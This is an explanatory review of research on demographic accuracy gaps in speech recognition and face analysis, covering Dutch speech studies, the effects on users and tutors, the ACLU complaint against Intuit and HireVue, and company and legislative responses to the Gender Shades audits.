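### Dutch speakers in 2021 and 2026

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tested both older and newer systems on the same collection of Dutch speech. In *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021) built a recognizer with separate acoustic and language models and trained it on 483 hours of speech from the Netherlands. They tested it on people reading aloud and talking to a machine, with these word error rates in percent:

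| Group | Reading, female | Reading, male | Talking to a machine, female | Talking to a machine, male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native children, 7–11 | 34.8 | 35.7 | 43.5 | 43.3 |
| Native teenagers, 12–16 | 16.5 | 20.1 | 34.4 | 36.2 |
| Native adults over 65 | 22.3 | 27.9 | 37.8 | 42.5 |
| Non-native children, 7–16 | 54.3 | 55.9 | 60.9 | 62.1 |
| Non-native adults, 18–60 | 57.3 | 56.1 | 61.2 | 61.5 |

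Non-native speakers fared worst by far. Regional accents affected error rates mostly among older people. When reading aloud, the error rate was 35.7 percent for older adults from the south of the Netherlands and 17.0 percent for those from the north. Among native teenagers, error rates differed by only 6 percentage points between regions.

Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) used these recordings again in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups* to test nine systems from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, and three of their own. The largest age gap in any system was 16.1 points, slightly below the 16.9 points between children and teenagers reading aloud in 2021. All 12 systems therefore had a narrower gap between those two groups than the 2021 system did, though not necessarily by much. The largest gap between native and non-native speakers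 was 41.4 points, compared with 38.5 in 2021, so at least one newer system had a wider gap.

Zhang and colleagues also found that Microsoft's commercial Dutch system made more errors in July 2025 than in June 2024 in 19 of 20 combinations of speaker group and type of speech. The gap between non-native adults and native teenagers still narrowed in three of the four types of speech. In two of those three, it narrowed only because errors increased more for the teenagers than for the non-native adults.

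*Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper* (2025) reports that further training on the same Dutch collection cut Whisper's errors for children, older people and non-native speakers by 65 to 81 percent. Some of that gain may be specific to the collection, as some was when Li and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on CORAAL.

### Are men or women served worse?

Error rates were higher for men than for women in the 2020 audit and in eight of the ten comparisons in the Dutch table. Feng and colleagues write that this was true of every group and both types of speech, but their results include two exceptions. The training data for their recognizer came from 1,678 men and 1,185 women, so a shortage of male speakers can't explain the men's higher error rates.

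Other studies had different results. In *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (2024), Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues tested two multilingual models on 19 languages and found that the gender with lower accuracy varied by language and model. *AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation of models that process audio, found no significant difference between men and women for OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe on a collection of audiobook recordings. The smaller GPT-4o Mini Transcribe and some Gemini models were more accurate for men. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), error rates were higher for men than for women among both Vietnamese and Spanish speakers.

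| Study | Type of speech | Who had more errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tatman | English word lists | Women |
| Tatman and Kasten | English passage read aloud | No reliable difference |
| Koenecke and colleagues | American interviews | Men |
| Feng and colleagues | Dutch, read aloud or spoken to a machine | Men, in most groups |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same Dutch collection | Almost no reliable difference |
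| Ginjala and colleagues, Fair-Speech | American English, identical sentences | Men, with all nine models |
| Ginjala and colleagues, Common Voice | English, varied sentences | Almost no difference |
| *AHELM* | English audiobooks | Women with some models, no reliable difference with most |

The two results from Ginjala and colleagues are the most informative because they come from the same models. The larger Qwen model had error rates of 3.1 percent for women and 6.8 percent for men on Fair-Speech, but 8.0 percent for both on Common Voice. The difference in the gap must come from the speakers or the recordings. Ginjala and colleagues think that having everyone read the same sentences revealed a gap that varied sentences had hidden. The men in Fair-Speech may also have differed from the women in ethnicity, accent or equipment.

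How people speak probably matters too. Informal speech may have raised men's error rates in the 2020 interviews, but it can't explain the Fair-Speech results, because those speakers were all reading.

How researchers run the software can also change the result. Fuckner and colleagues gave Whisper large-v2 the Dutch recordings in stretches of several minutes and found error rates of 13 to 21 percent, with better results for women. Zhang and colleagues later gave the same model one utterance at a time, so it had less context. Its error rates rose to between 23 and 37 percent, with no significant gender gap.

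Some of the disagreement is statistical. Zhang and colleagues measured gender gaps of up to 11.7 points, but the only statistically significant one was so small that they called it negligible. Most of the differences in read Dutch still favoured women, which fits the 2021 result, although all the systems were tested on the same speakers, so the results are not independent. *AHELM*, by contrast, tested so many models that a few significant results are likely to appear by chance. Zhang and colleagues also cite Tatman's 2017 study as finding worse results for men, when it found worse results for women.

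It may also be a mistake to look for a single gender gap across all speakers. Roll and Graham cite *Modeling gender and dialect bias in automatic speech recognition*, a 2024 study by Harris, Mgbahurike and colleagues, to support the point that gender gaps can depend on a speaker's other traits. The 2020 audit showed the same pattern, with the lowest accuracy for Black men. No study appears to have checked whether this is still true of a service from 2025 or 2026.

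## What the errors do to the people who use these systems

How much an error matters depends on what people use the software for. A misheard song title wastes a few seconds, but a badly transcribed job interview could keep someone from being hired. Few researchers have studied these consequences. Cunningham and colleagues found that most studies of how people experience speech recognition did not measure differences in accuracy, so we rarely know both the error rates and the experiences of the same speakers.

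### Two weeks of diaries

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 Black Americans to keep a diary of their use of voice technology for two weeks. Participants recorded one-minute videos, answered questions after using it, and re-enacted things that had gone wrong. They lived in or near seven large cities and received $150 each. The research team included Google employees, and every participant used voice technology in at least one Google product.

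Some errors had consequences for other people. One participant's phone called the wrong person, which led to an awkward conversation. Another participant's message came out with the opposite meaning and wasted a lot of someone else's time. More often, people had to correct a text or do the task by hand.

Of the 30 participants, 28 said they had changed the way they spoke to get better results, for example by speaking more clearly or avoiding slang. The table shows the percentage who reported each emotion, first about errors and then about having to change their speech.

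| Emotion | About errors | About changing their speech |
|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | 77 | 53 |
| Bothered | 58 | 67 |
| Disappointed | 55 | 40 |
| Angry | 52 | 33 |
| Anxious | 36 | not reported |
| Self-conscious | not reported | 17 |

These percentages don't apply to Black Americans in general. The researchers screened 1,865 people and accepted only those who had experienced errors and believed the way they spoke had caused them. People who believe this are likely to try speaking differently, so the selection alone could explain why nearly all the participants had done so. The study also had no white participants, and anyone may get angry when a phone calls the wrong person. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that some of these errors may be just as common for other users.

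Of the 28 participants asked whether they had to change their speech because the technology doesn't understand people of their racial group, 15 agreed, 9 disagreed and 4 were neutral. Most participants blamed the technology, and only five blamed the way they had spoken. These results don't support the claim in the paper's discussion that African Americans blame their race rather than the system.

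*Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (2023) randomly assigned 108 Black and white participants to a voice assistant programmed to make either many errors or few. Black participants who got the error-prone version were more self-conscious, had lower self-esteem and were in a worse mood than those who got the version that made few errors. White participants did not show this pattern.

Because participants were randomly assigned, the errors probably caused the difference among Black participants, but groups of about 27 people are too small to measure it precisely. The result also suggests that equal error rates might not mean equal harm, since the same mistake may hurt more if it reminds someone of being misunderstood because of their race.

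### A survey in four places

Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed a larger and more varied group between July 2023 and August 2025. They recruited 494 people and analysed responses from the 215 who had the backgrounds they sought and had nearly completed the survey. The Atlanta participants were mostly Black, and those from the Gulf Coast were Black or French Creole speakers from Mississippi and Louisiana. The Miami Beach group included Hispanic and Black people with Caribbean backgrounds, and most of the Tucson group were Native American. The table gives percentages, except in the first row.

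| | Atlanta | Gulf Coast | Miami Beach | Tucson | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 86 | 61 | 43 | 25 | 215 |
| Cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion | 44 | 52 | 63 | 72 | 53 |
| Speech taken out of context | 37 | 48 | 70 | 76 | 51 |
| Self-conscious about their speech | 17 | 36 | 26 | 44 | 27 |
| Repeat themselves after an error | 87 | 75 | 84 | 84 | 83 |
| Stop using the technology | 48 | 36 | 56 | 80 | 50 |

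Liang and Wassink interpret the last row to mean that people gave up speech recognition completely. That is probably too strong, because all participants said they used voice technology regularly. The question was about what they did when a system failed, so many may have meant that they gave up on that task or product.

The Tucson group reported the most problems, but it had only 25 people. The researchers recruited participants at community centres and a conference of Black engineers in Atlanta, but among university students and staff in Miami Beach. Differences in age, education or interest in the subject could therefore explain some of the variation between the groups.

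The open-ended answers help explain why people might feel bad about a machine's mistake. One Gulf Coast participant described putting on a "white voice" for Siri. An Atlanta participant wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." A Tucson participant always thought at first that they must be doing something wrong, even though they knew it wasn't their fault. Liang and Wassink write that self-blame was most common on the Gulf Coast, but they give no counts, and their main examples come from Tucson and Atlanta.

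Despite these experiences, 81 percent of participants expected a system to understand them at least three-quarters of the time, and 75 percent were willing to provide voice recordings to improve it. One of them added that the companies should pay for this.

The survey did not include speakers of mainstream American English. Almost everyone repeats themselves to a voice assistant at times, so the 83 percent who did so can't be attributed to dialect. The reports of cultural exclusion are more specific, but the survey doesn't show how many white users would report something similar.

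*It's Kind of Like Code-Switching* (2022) studied older Black adults who used a Google Home speaker to look for health information, and found that they had to change how they spoke to be understood. Having to do this may matter more when the subject is health, because someone who gives up on a question may go without the answer.

### How transcription errors changed ratings of tutors

The clearest evidence that recognition errors can distort a judgement about people comes from education. For *It feels like we’re not meeting the criteria* (2025), Ezema, Chandler and colleagues worked with an American non-profit that provides online maths tutoring to schools in low-income districts. The non-profit records the sessions, and Whisper transcribes them. A classifier based on the language model RoBERTa then searches the transcripts for "talk moves", things tutors say to get students to think and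 take part, such as asking them to explain their reasoning. Coaches use charts of these talk moves to help tutors improve.

The researchers compared recordings of 18 Black and 16 white tutors. They matched 6,286 utterances from each group on the speaker's pronouns and approximate age, utterance length and background noise level. Whisper's word error rate was 48 percent for Black tutors and 39 percent for white ones. Whisper sometimes repeats a word many times, which can inflate these figures, but a measure that limits this effect still gave 31 and 24 percent.

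As in the 2020 audit, an accuracy gap remained when Black and white tutors said the same short phrases. Ezema and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the sound of the speech. They did not measure how much African American English the tutors used.

To see how the errors affected the ratings, the researchers used 7,292 utterances from 13 Black and 13 white tutors. Human experts had already marked the talk moves in these utterances. The researchers ran the classifier once on human transcripts and once on Whisper's. The table shows the percentage of utterances in which each method found a talk move.

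| Method | Black tutors | White tutors | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 27.1 | 23.3 | 3.8 |
| Classifier with human transcripts | 25.5 | 22.2 | 3.3 |
| Classifier with Whisper transcripts | 20.2 | 19.8 | 0.4 |

In 1,000 utterances by Black tutors, the experts would find 271 talk moves and the automatic system would report 202, or 69 fewer. For white tutors, the system would report 35 fewer than the experts. Both groups would look worse than they were, but the Black tutors would lose almost all of their lead over the white tutors.

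Whisper's transcripts also made the classifier's labels less accurate. Ezema and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. When the same classifier used Whisper's transcripts instead of human ones, its score fell from 0.66 to 0.51 for Black tutors and from 0.64 to 0.54 for white tutors.

The claim that Whisper erased the Black tutors' advantage is less certain. The difference in the experts' ratings was not statistically significant, so chance could explain why these 13 Black tutors used more talk moves than the 13 white tutors. The classifier found a significant difference with human transcripts and not with Whisper's, but that doesn't establish that the two results differ from each other. After the researchers adjusted for repeated recordings of the same tutors, Black tutors' odds of a talk move were 56 percent higher than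 white tutors' with human transcripts and still 31 percent higher with Whisper's. With so few tutors, the true reduction could be much larger or smaller than the table suggests.

### What fine-tuning repaired

Ezema and colleagues then fine-tuned Whisper on about 8,000 utterances from each group. Half the utterances came from white tutors, although the paper's abstract describes this as training on Black speech. The table shows results for the 26 tutors whose talk moves the experts had marked.

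| | Black tutors | White tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate, original Whisper | 44% | 32% |
| Word error rate, fine-tuned Whisper | 35% | 28% |
| Classifier's F1 score, original Whisper | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Classifier's F1 score, fine-tuned Whisper | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Classifier's F1 score, human transcripts | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Fine-tuning narrowed the gap in word error rates between Black and white tutors from 12 percentage points to 7. For Black tutors, it recovered about half of the accuracy the classifier had lost by using machine transcripts, but for white tutors it recovered none, even though their transcripts improved. The classifier was still somewhat more likely to mislabel an utterance by a Black tutor, but this difference was now just short of statistical significance.

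The paper doesn't report how many talk moves the classifier found after fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the Black tutors regained their lead. The model wasn't fine-tuned on the test utterances, but it may have been fine-tuned on other speech from some of the same people. If so, tutors who join later might benefit less.

The researchers also tried leaving Whisper unchanged and training the classifier on both human and machine transcripts, to make it more robust to transcription errors. The F1 score rose only from 0.51 to 0.52 for Black tutors and fell from 0.54 to 0.51 for white tutors. The gap shrank mostly because the classifier became less accurate for white tutors.

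The study did not find that any tutor lost pay or a job. Only coaches saw the automatic feedback, and the non-profit used it for training rather than evaluation. The quotation in the title comes from a Black teacher talking about why teachers leave the profession, not from a tutor describing this software. But a school that used the same ratings to decide promotions would underrate Black tutors more than it underrated white tutors.

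### Gender labels in use

There is less research on how gender classification affects people. For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people, three of whom designed technology. The interviewees' attitudes toward gender classification were overwhelmingly negative. They doubted that software could recognize something as subjective as gender, and they worried about privacy and the harm of being misgendered by a machine.

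These interviews are evidence of what people fear, but not of how often it happens. The fear of wrong labels was reasonable, given how often commercial services mislabelled trans men in a test by Scheuerman and colleagues the following year. A more accurate classifier would not remove the other objections, because a person may not want a camera to classify their gender, even correctly.

The practical consequences of a wrong label, if any, depend on how a company uses it. In March 2019, Berlin's public transport company, BVG, set up a ticket machine that scanned faces and offered women a 21 percent discount, to draw attention to the gender pay gap. A woman misclassified as a man would have missed the discount.

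Giggle, an Australian social app for women, required new users to submit a selfie and used Kairos's gender classification software to decide who could join. In 2020 Giggle warned on its website that the software would have trouble verifying trans women. Kairos's classifier had also often mislabelled darker-skinned women in the 2018 retest, so it may have had trouble with them on Giggle too. Giggle may have used a better version, but no one appears to have published its error rates for the app's users.

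The best-known dispute about Giggle arose from a human decision rather than a classification error. In 2021 the software accepted a selfie from Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman, but the company removed her later that year after its founder looked at the picture. In August 2024 the Federal Court of Australia ruled that the removal was indirect discrimination and awarded her 10,000 Australian dollars, and Giggle appealed. As Tickle's removal shows, human review doesn't necessarily protect users from exclusion.

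### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

Employers can use speech recognition to transcribe recorded job interviews and other software to score the answers. On March 19, 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other lawyers filed a complaint about such a system with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The complaint is against Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, and HireVue, which sells a video interview platform.

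The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) concerns D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent. D.K. had worked for Intuit during five tax seasons, earned a bonus every year and led a team of tax preparers. In 2024 she applied for promotion to seasonal manager, and Intuit asked her to complete a HireVue interview. According to the complaint:

- D.K. asked for captions typed by a human so that she could follow the spoken questions. Intuit replied that HireVue had subtitles, but she found no way to turn them on and had to rely on less accurate automatic captions from her browser.
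- HireVue's software probably transcribed D.K.'s answers badly and gave her a lower score as a result.
- Intuit turned her down in August 2024. Feedback the following month advised her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

In an account published by the ACLU of Oklahoma, D.K. called a comment on her interview "deeply offensive" to her as a Deaf woman. The complaint alleges discrimination based on disability and race under Colorado and federal law.

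Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit said the claims had no merit and that it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

HireVue's answer matters because the claim about transcription depends on whether software scored the interview. The complaint offers only indirect evidence that it did. D.K. inferred from the feedback's return address and generic wording that HireVue's software had written it, but the complaint includes neither a transcript nor a score. It cites research in which several speech recognizers got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, as well as the 2020 audit and other research on race. Those studies make a bad transcript plausible, but they did not test HireVue's product. The claim about captions doesn't depend on how anyone scored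 the interview.

The complaint also describes an earlier problem that HireVue's denial doesn't address. During D.K.'s first year at Intuit, the company used its own software to check whether employees followed a script on customer calls. According to the complaint, D.K. received a low score even though her customers were satisfied, and learned after a meeting with her manager that the software had misheard her. Intuit allegedly said it couldn't fix the measurement, so it moved her from phone calls to text chat.

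A complaint like this is a request for an agency to investigate, not a finding that the law was broken. Public Justice, one of the organizations representing D.K., lists no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, and no ruling or settlement appears to have become public.

In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate another seller of hiring tests, Criteria Corporation. The complaint is mainly about a test of emotional intelligence that resembles diagnostic tests for autism, but the ACLU is also concerned that Criteria's AI video interview tools may work less well for disabled people, people with accents, and Black, Latine and Indigenous speakers. In its announcement, the ACLU does not identify anyone who lost a job because of a bad transcript.

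### How common is this harm?

Nobody knows how often recognition errors deprive people of a job, a good rating or access to a service. The diary study and the survey can't provide a rate because they did not sample users at random. Complaints can't provide one either, because few people know enough to complain. D.K. learned why her call score was low only because she could discuss it with her manager. An outside applicant who fails a video interview usually won't see the transcript, so they can't tell a recognition error from an ordinary rejection.

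Error rates alone don't show how transcription errors affect hiring decisions. Many wrong words might have no effect on an interview's score, or a single one might change it. A changed score matters only if it moves the applicant across the cutoff for rejection. An employer could measure the effect by having people transcribe a random sample of interviews, scoring both versions and counting how many decisions change in each group. Ezema and colleagues did the first part of this test for tutors, but no seller of hiring software appears to have published one.

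## How companies, researchers and lawmakers responded

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru gave the companies named in Gender Shades their results before making them public. This procedure closely resembled the one used by security researchers, who document a software flaw, tell the company privately, give it time to respond, and then publish their findings whether or not the company has fixed anything.

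On December 19, 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent Microsoft, IBM and Face++ their paper with the company names removed. (Their project page gives the date as December 22, but the intervals published later are consistent only with December 19.) The *New York Times* named the companies on February 9, 2018, and Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference two weeks later. IBM had replied in time for her to present its new figures alongside the audit's.

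IBM released a new version on February 23, 66 days after the private notice. Microsoft took 189 days and Face++ took 190, so both released theirs in late June. Raji and Buolamwini later argued that naming several competitors at once puts pressure on all of them, because none wants to be the last to improve. The three release dates are consistent with this argument but too few to test it.

### What the companies said they had fixed

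IBM's reply weakens the case that the audit prompted its new classifier. The company wrote that it had been working on the new service for nine months, so since around May 2017, long before the auditors contacted it. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News that the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper". The new model used half a million images with a more balanced mix of people and a different neural network. Puri added that IBM had chosen to address Buolamwini's questions directly and had looked at her benchmark. Hearing from the auditors may therefore have affected how IBM tested its classifier more than its decision to build a new one. This is IBM's own account, but it fits the early release date.

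Microsoft replied that it had already taken steps to improve accuracy, without saying which. Face++ had not answered by February 6, 2018. A year later, Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) reported that Face++'s owner, Megvii, did not immediately return messages and that Microsoft declined to comment. Raji and Buolamwini looked only at English-language sources, so they may have missed a response in Chinese.

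When Microsoft announced its new version in June 2018, it said its engineers had expanded their training and test data, started collecting new data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and made the classifier more precise. It also said errors had fallen by up to 20 times for darker-skinned men and women and by nine times for all women.

Customers can't work out from such ratios how often the product is wrong unless they know the original error rate. A twentyfold reduction could mean going from 40 to 2 percent or from 20 to 1 percent. ID Tech Wire pointed out that Microsoft did not disclose the differences that remained. The auditors' retest found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped from 20.8 to 1.5 percent, a reduction of about 14 times, so Microsoft's claim was roughly right.

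### IBM's 3.46 percent

IBM published an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women, measured on its own copy of the benchmark. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 percent. They traced the difference to IBM's counting only answers with a confidence above 99 percent, while they counted every label the product returned.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a classifier labels 271 women and gets 46 wrong, as IBM's did in the retest, and that a strict threshold then discards 71 of its answers:

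| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Errors among answers given | Women without a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer counted | 225 | 46 | 0 | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| Only confident answers counted | 193 | 7 | 71 | 3.5% | 28.8% |

The error rate falls by four-fifths, but fewer women receive a correct label. Whether this is an improvement depends on the use. Someone sorting a photo archive may prefer no label to a wrong one, but a woman at an automatic gate is held up by either. An error rate for answers above a confidence threshold is of little use unless the company also reports how many answers it discarded from each group.

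Muthukumar and colleagues at IBM found almost the same error rate as the auditors on their own copy of the benchmark, without a confidence threshold, so the product had not looked worse because of something unusual in the auditors' pictures.

The threshold may not explain the whole difference. Muthukumar and colleagues also found that Watson gave almost all darker-skinned women an extremely high score for one label or the other, including many it mislabelled. A threshold removes only the errors that score below it. The 99 percent setting may have been strict enough to catch most of these high-scoring errors, but IBM's 3.46 percent figure also came from an earlier test than the auditors' figure, and nobody appears to have published results for the August version at that threshold.

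ITIF wrongly wrote that the first study had found an error rate of 16.97 percent. That figure is from the retest, and the first audit had found 34.7 percent. In June 2018 IBM announced a nearly tenfold drop in its error rate for face analysis, which matches the ratio of 34.7 to 3.46. If IBM used those figures, it compared a result that counted every answer with one that counted only confident answers. When the auditors counted every answer in both tests, the error rate fell by half.

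### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the retest, which had found that Rekognition mislabelled 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women. Matt Wood, the general manager for AI at Amazon Web Services, called the research misleading in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. His three main objections concerned the task, the confidence threshold and the version of Rekognition tested.

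Wood argued that gender classification and face recognition use different technology and different training data, so errors in one can't be used to judge the other. Raji and Buolamwini had invited this objection by writing that they wanted to expose weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products". Wood was right that a wrong gender label is not a false match. But the auditors had measured and reported errors in gender classification, so his objection applies to how they and the newspapers described the result, not to the error rate.

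Wood then switched from gender classification to face recognition, citing a test in which Amazon compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a million other faces and found no false matches at a 99 percent threshold. The test did not measure the accuracy of gender labels. It is also incomplete as a test of recognition, because a system can avoid false matches by returning very few matches, and Wood did not say how many correct matches Amazon's system missed.

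Wood wrote that results can't be interpreted without knowing the confidence threshold. Amazon's documentation recommended a threshold of 99 percent wherever a wrong gender label could harm someone, and the auditors had applied none. A customer who followed the advice might well have received fewer wrong labels. However, the auditors had treated all five products the same way, and Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women was 1.5 percent, so the missing threshold can't explain why Amazon did so much worse than its competitors.

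Buolamwini replied that software can be confident and wrong, and that many customers keep the default settings, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. A police customer's statement soon supported the second point. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, told the website Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." It later said that it used Rekognition only for leads and that officers made the decisions.

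Amazon's advice had also varied. *About-Face*, a timeline by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), lists an Amazon blog post that described police use with a threshold of 85 percent. When the ACLU published a critical test, Amazon recommended at least 95 percent and then, on the same day, 99 percent. After the Gizmodo report, Wood defended the sheriff's office by saying that people reviewed every lead, and Amazon later returned to recommending 99 percent. These events show that a recommendation in the documentation is weak evidence of what customers do, though they all concern face recognition and don't show what threshold customers used for gender labels.

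The auditors tested Rekognition in August 2018 and published the results in January 2019, but Amazon had updated the product in November. Amazon's Matt Wood objected that the figures no longer described the current version, and he was right. They did describe what customers had been using a few months earlier, and Buolamwini asked how many customers had moved to the new version. Companies can make this objection to almost any audit, since they update their products faster than researchers publish.

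Amazon could have answered all three objections by publishing better figures, and it came close to doing so. Wood reported testing the new version on more than 12,000 pictures, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and said there was no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. In a test that large, a gap of 31 points would have been obvious. Either the update had removed most of the gap, or Amazon's pictures were easier, or the ethnic groups combined people with very different skin tones. Nobody outside Amazon could tell which, because the post didn't give the error rates, the threshold or the source of the pictures.

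Amazon could easily have produced the most useful figures by running its gender classifier, with and without the 99 percent threshold, on the photographs it had already collected from parliamentary websites for its recognition test. IBM's researchers had run a similar test without a threshold. Wood wrote only that Amazon had been unable to reproduce the study's results.

Wood also said the researchers had not taken up Amazon's offers to collaborate. Biometric Update reported that Amazon had not responded directly to the researchers, and that its software was no more accurate when they retested it a couple of months later.

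### The researchers' open letter

In spring 2019, AI researchers published an open letter that rejected Amazon's criticism and asked the company to stop selling Rekognition to the police. Metz and Singer, in *AI experts question Amazon’s facial-recognition technology*, counted at least 25 signers, including people at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. According to VentureBeat, the signers also included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon. The number grew to around 45, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*, and to 73, according to POGO's timeline.

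The signers disputed Wood's claim that face analysis and face recognition are completely different. Developers can train both on the same collections of faces, so a shortage of darker-skinned women in those collections could affect both. Errors in a company's gender classifier are therefore a good reason to test its face recognition, but they can't replace that test, because the face recognition system may have other training data or fail on different people.

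They also gave two reasons not to sell Rekognition to the police that would apply even if Amazon's gender classifier had made no mistakes. They pointed out that no law or required standard governed how the police used Rekognition, and they warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer more than it deserves.

Amazon had also said that the researchers refused to make their data and testing parameters public. POGO called this false because the method had been public for about a year. The benchmark pictures were not public, so Amazon was right in one small respect, but it could have assembled a copy, as IBM had.

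### The hearings of 2019

On May 22, 2019, Joy Buolamwini presented both audits to the House oversight committee and asked for a moratorium on police adoption of face recognition until Congress regulated it (Buolamwini, 2019, *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*). In June, she showed the House science committee the same chart of error rates (Buolamwini, 2019).

The audits alone could not support a moratorium on face recognition, because they had tested gender classification. Buolamwini's May testimony added research on face recognition itself. One study, backed by the Department of Homeland Security, had tested 11 commercial systems and found that how much light a person's skin reflects affected accuracy more than any other trait. Buolamwini also described people whom face recognition had reportedly misidentified, including a student wrongly named as a suspect in the 2019 Easter bombings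 in Sri Lanka. American police did not have to publish how accurate their systems were, so lawmakers couldn't tell how common such mistakes were.

The testimony gives the audit's highest error rate for lighter-skinned men as .08 percent, but the correct figure is 0.8 percent. The mistake hardly affects the argument because the gap between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women is so large.

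Buolamwini told the committee that software able to recognize skin type could help the police single people out by race, and cited a report that IBM had used New York police camera footage to develop a video search by skin tone. Better accuracy would make such a tool more effective, so she asked for regulation as well as more accurate software. She wanted lawmakers to regulate all face analysis, including gender classification, and not only software that identifies people.

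Written testimony published by the House Oversight Committee warned that accuracy standards could make matters worse by leading to "checkbox certification", in which a company passes a narrow test and then calls its product safe and fair regardless of how customers use it. The testimony called for a halt to the use of face recognition in sensitive settings by both companies and governments.

Microsoft took a position between Amazon and its critics. Its president, Brad Smith, had called for regulation of facial recognition in December 2018 and acknowledged that some uses could lead to discrimination, intrusions into privacy and mass surveillance. But he opposed a ban on all government use, which he said "risks being cruel in its humanitarian effect". He cited, among other examples, the search for missing children in New Delhi, although Biometric Update noted that Delhi's High Court had questioned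 how well that project worked.

Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited the audit in letters about face recognition to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the FBI and the Federal Trade Commission. Amazon shareholders also cited it in a letter asking the company to stop selling the technology to the police.

The audit is harder to connect to particular laws. San Francisco banned city use of face recognition in May 2019, a week before Buolamwini's first House testimony, and Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, also restricted it. Members of Congress proposed the Algorithmic Accountability Act, the Commercial Facial Recognition Privacy Act, the No Biometric Barriers Act and, in 2020, a moratorium on federal use. The audits were part of the debate around these measures, but so were a longer ACLU campaign for local control of police technology and concerns about privacy and surveillance,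 which could motivate a ban without evidence about gender classification.

### NIST's test of 189 algorithms

In late 2019 NIST published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms from a majority of the industry. Each algorithm had to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. False positives, in which an algorithm matches photographs of two different people, were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. NIST regularly found the highest rates among African American women.

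These are ratios, and the underlying rates can be very low. If an algorithm wrongly matched one in 100,000 pairs of white faces, a ratio of 10 would mean one false match in 10,000 pairs for the other group, and a ratio of 100 would mean one in 1,000. Such rates may hardly matter when a phone checks its owner's face, but in a police search through a million photographs, even a rate of one in 100,000 could produce about ten wrong candidates.

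Supporters of Gender Shades cited the NIST study as proof that the audit's concerns also applied to face recognition. The study shows that large differences between groups were common in face recognition software, but it can't confirm the audit's error rates because none of the algorithms in this test labelled gender. The worst-served groups were similar in both studies, which is suggestive, although the NIST test measured errors in matching faces rather than in labelling gender.

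The study also weakened one of Amazon's arguments, because critics now had direct evidence about the industry's face recognition and no longer had to draw conclusions about it from gender classification results. But it did not settle the dispute over Rekognition. Wood had written that Rekognition ran on Amazon's own large computer system and could not be downloaded for outside testing, although he said Amazon would welcome work with NIST on a suitable test.

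### From better accuracy to restricted use

At first the companies responded mainly by trying to make fewer errors. From 2020 they began to limit what customers could do.

| Date | Company | Step | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | IBM | New gender classifier | Accuracy |
| June 2018 | Microsoft and Face++ | New gender classifiers | Accuracy |
| November 2018 | Amazon | Updated face analysis | Accuracy |
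| Early 2019 | IBM | Diversity in Faces dataset | Accuracy |
| February 2020 | Google | Removed "man" and "woman" labels | Use |
| June 2020 | IBM | Left the face recognition market | Use |
| June 2020 | Amazon | Paused police use for at least a year | Use |
| June 2020 | Microsoft | Refused police sales until a federal law | Use |
| June 2022 | Microsoft | Began retiring gender labels | Use |

IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset with over a million annotations that was meant to help developers reduce bias, VentureBeat reported. IBM's representative told Insurance Journal that a "very fruitful relationship" with Buolamwini had informed it. In the accompanying research, IBM measured the skew in seven well-known face collections and found that between 64 and 95 percent of the people in each had lighter skin. Buolamwini used the results in her May testimony.

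But IBM had taken the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where the photographers had released them under Creative Commons licences, which allow other people to reuse them. The licences did not show whether the people in the pictures had agreed. Raji and Buolamwini objected that Flickr users could not have consented to the use of their pictures in a face recognition dataset.

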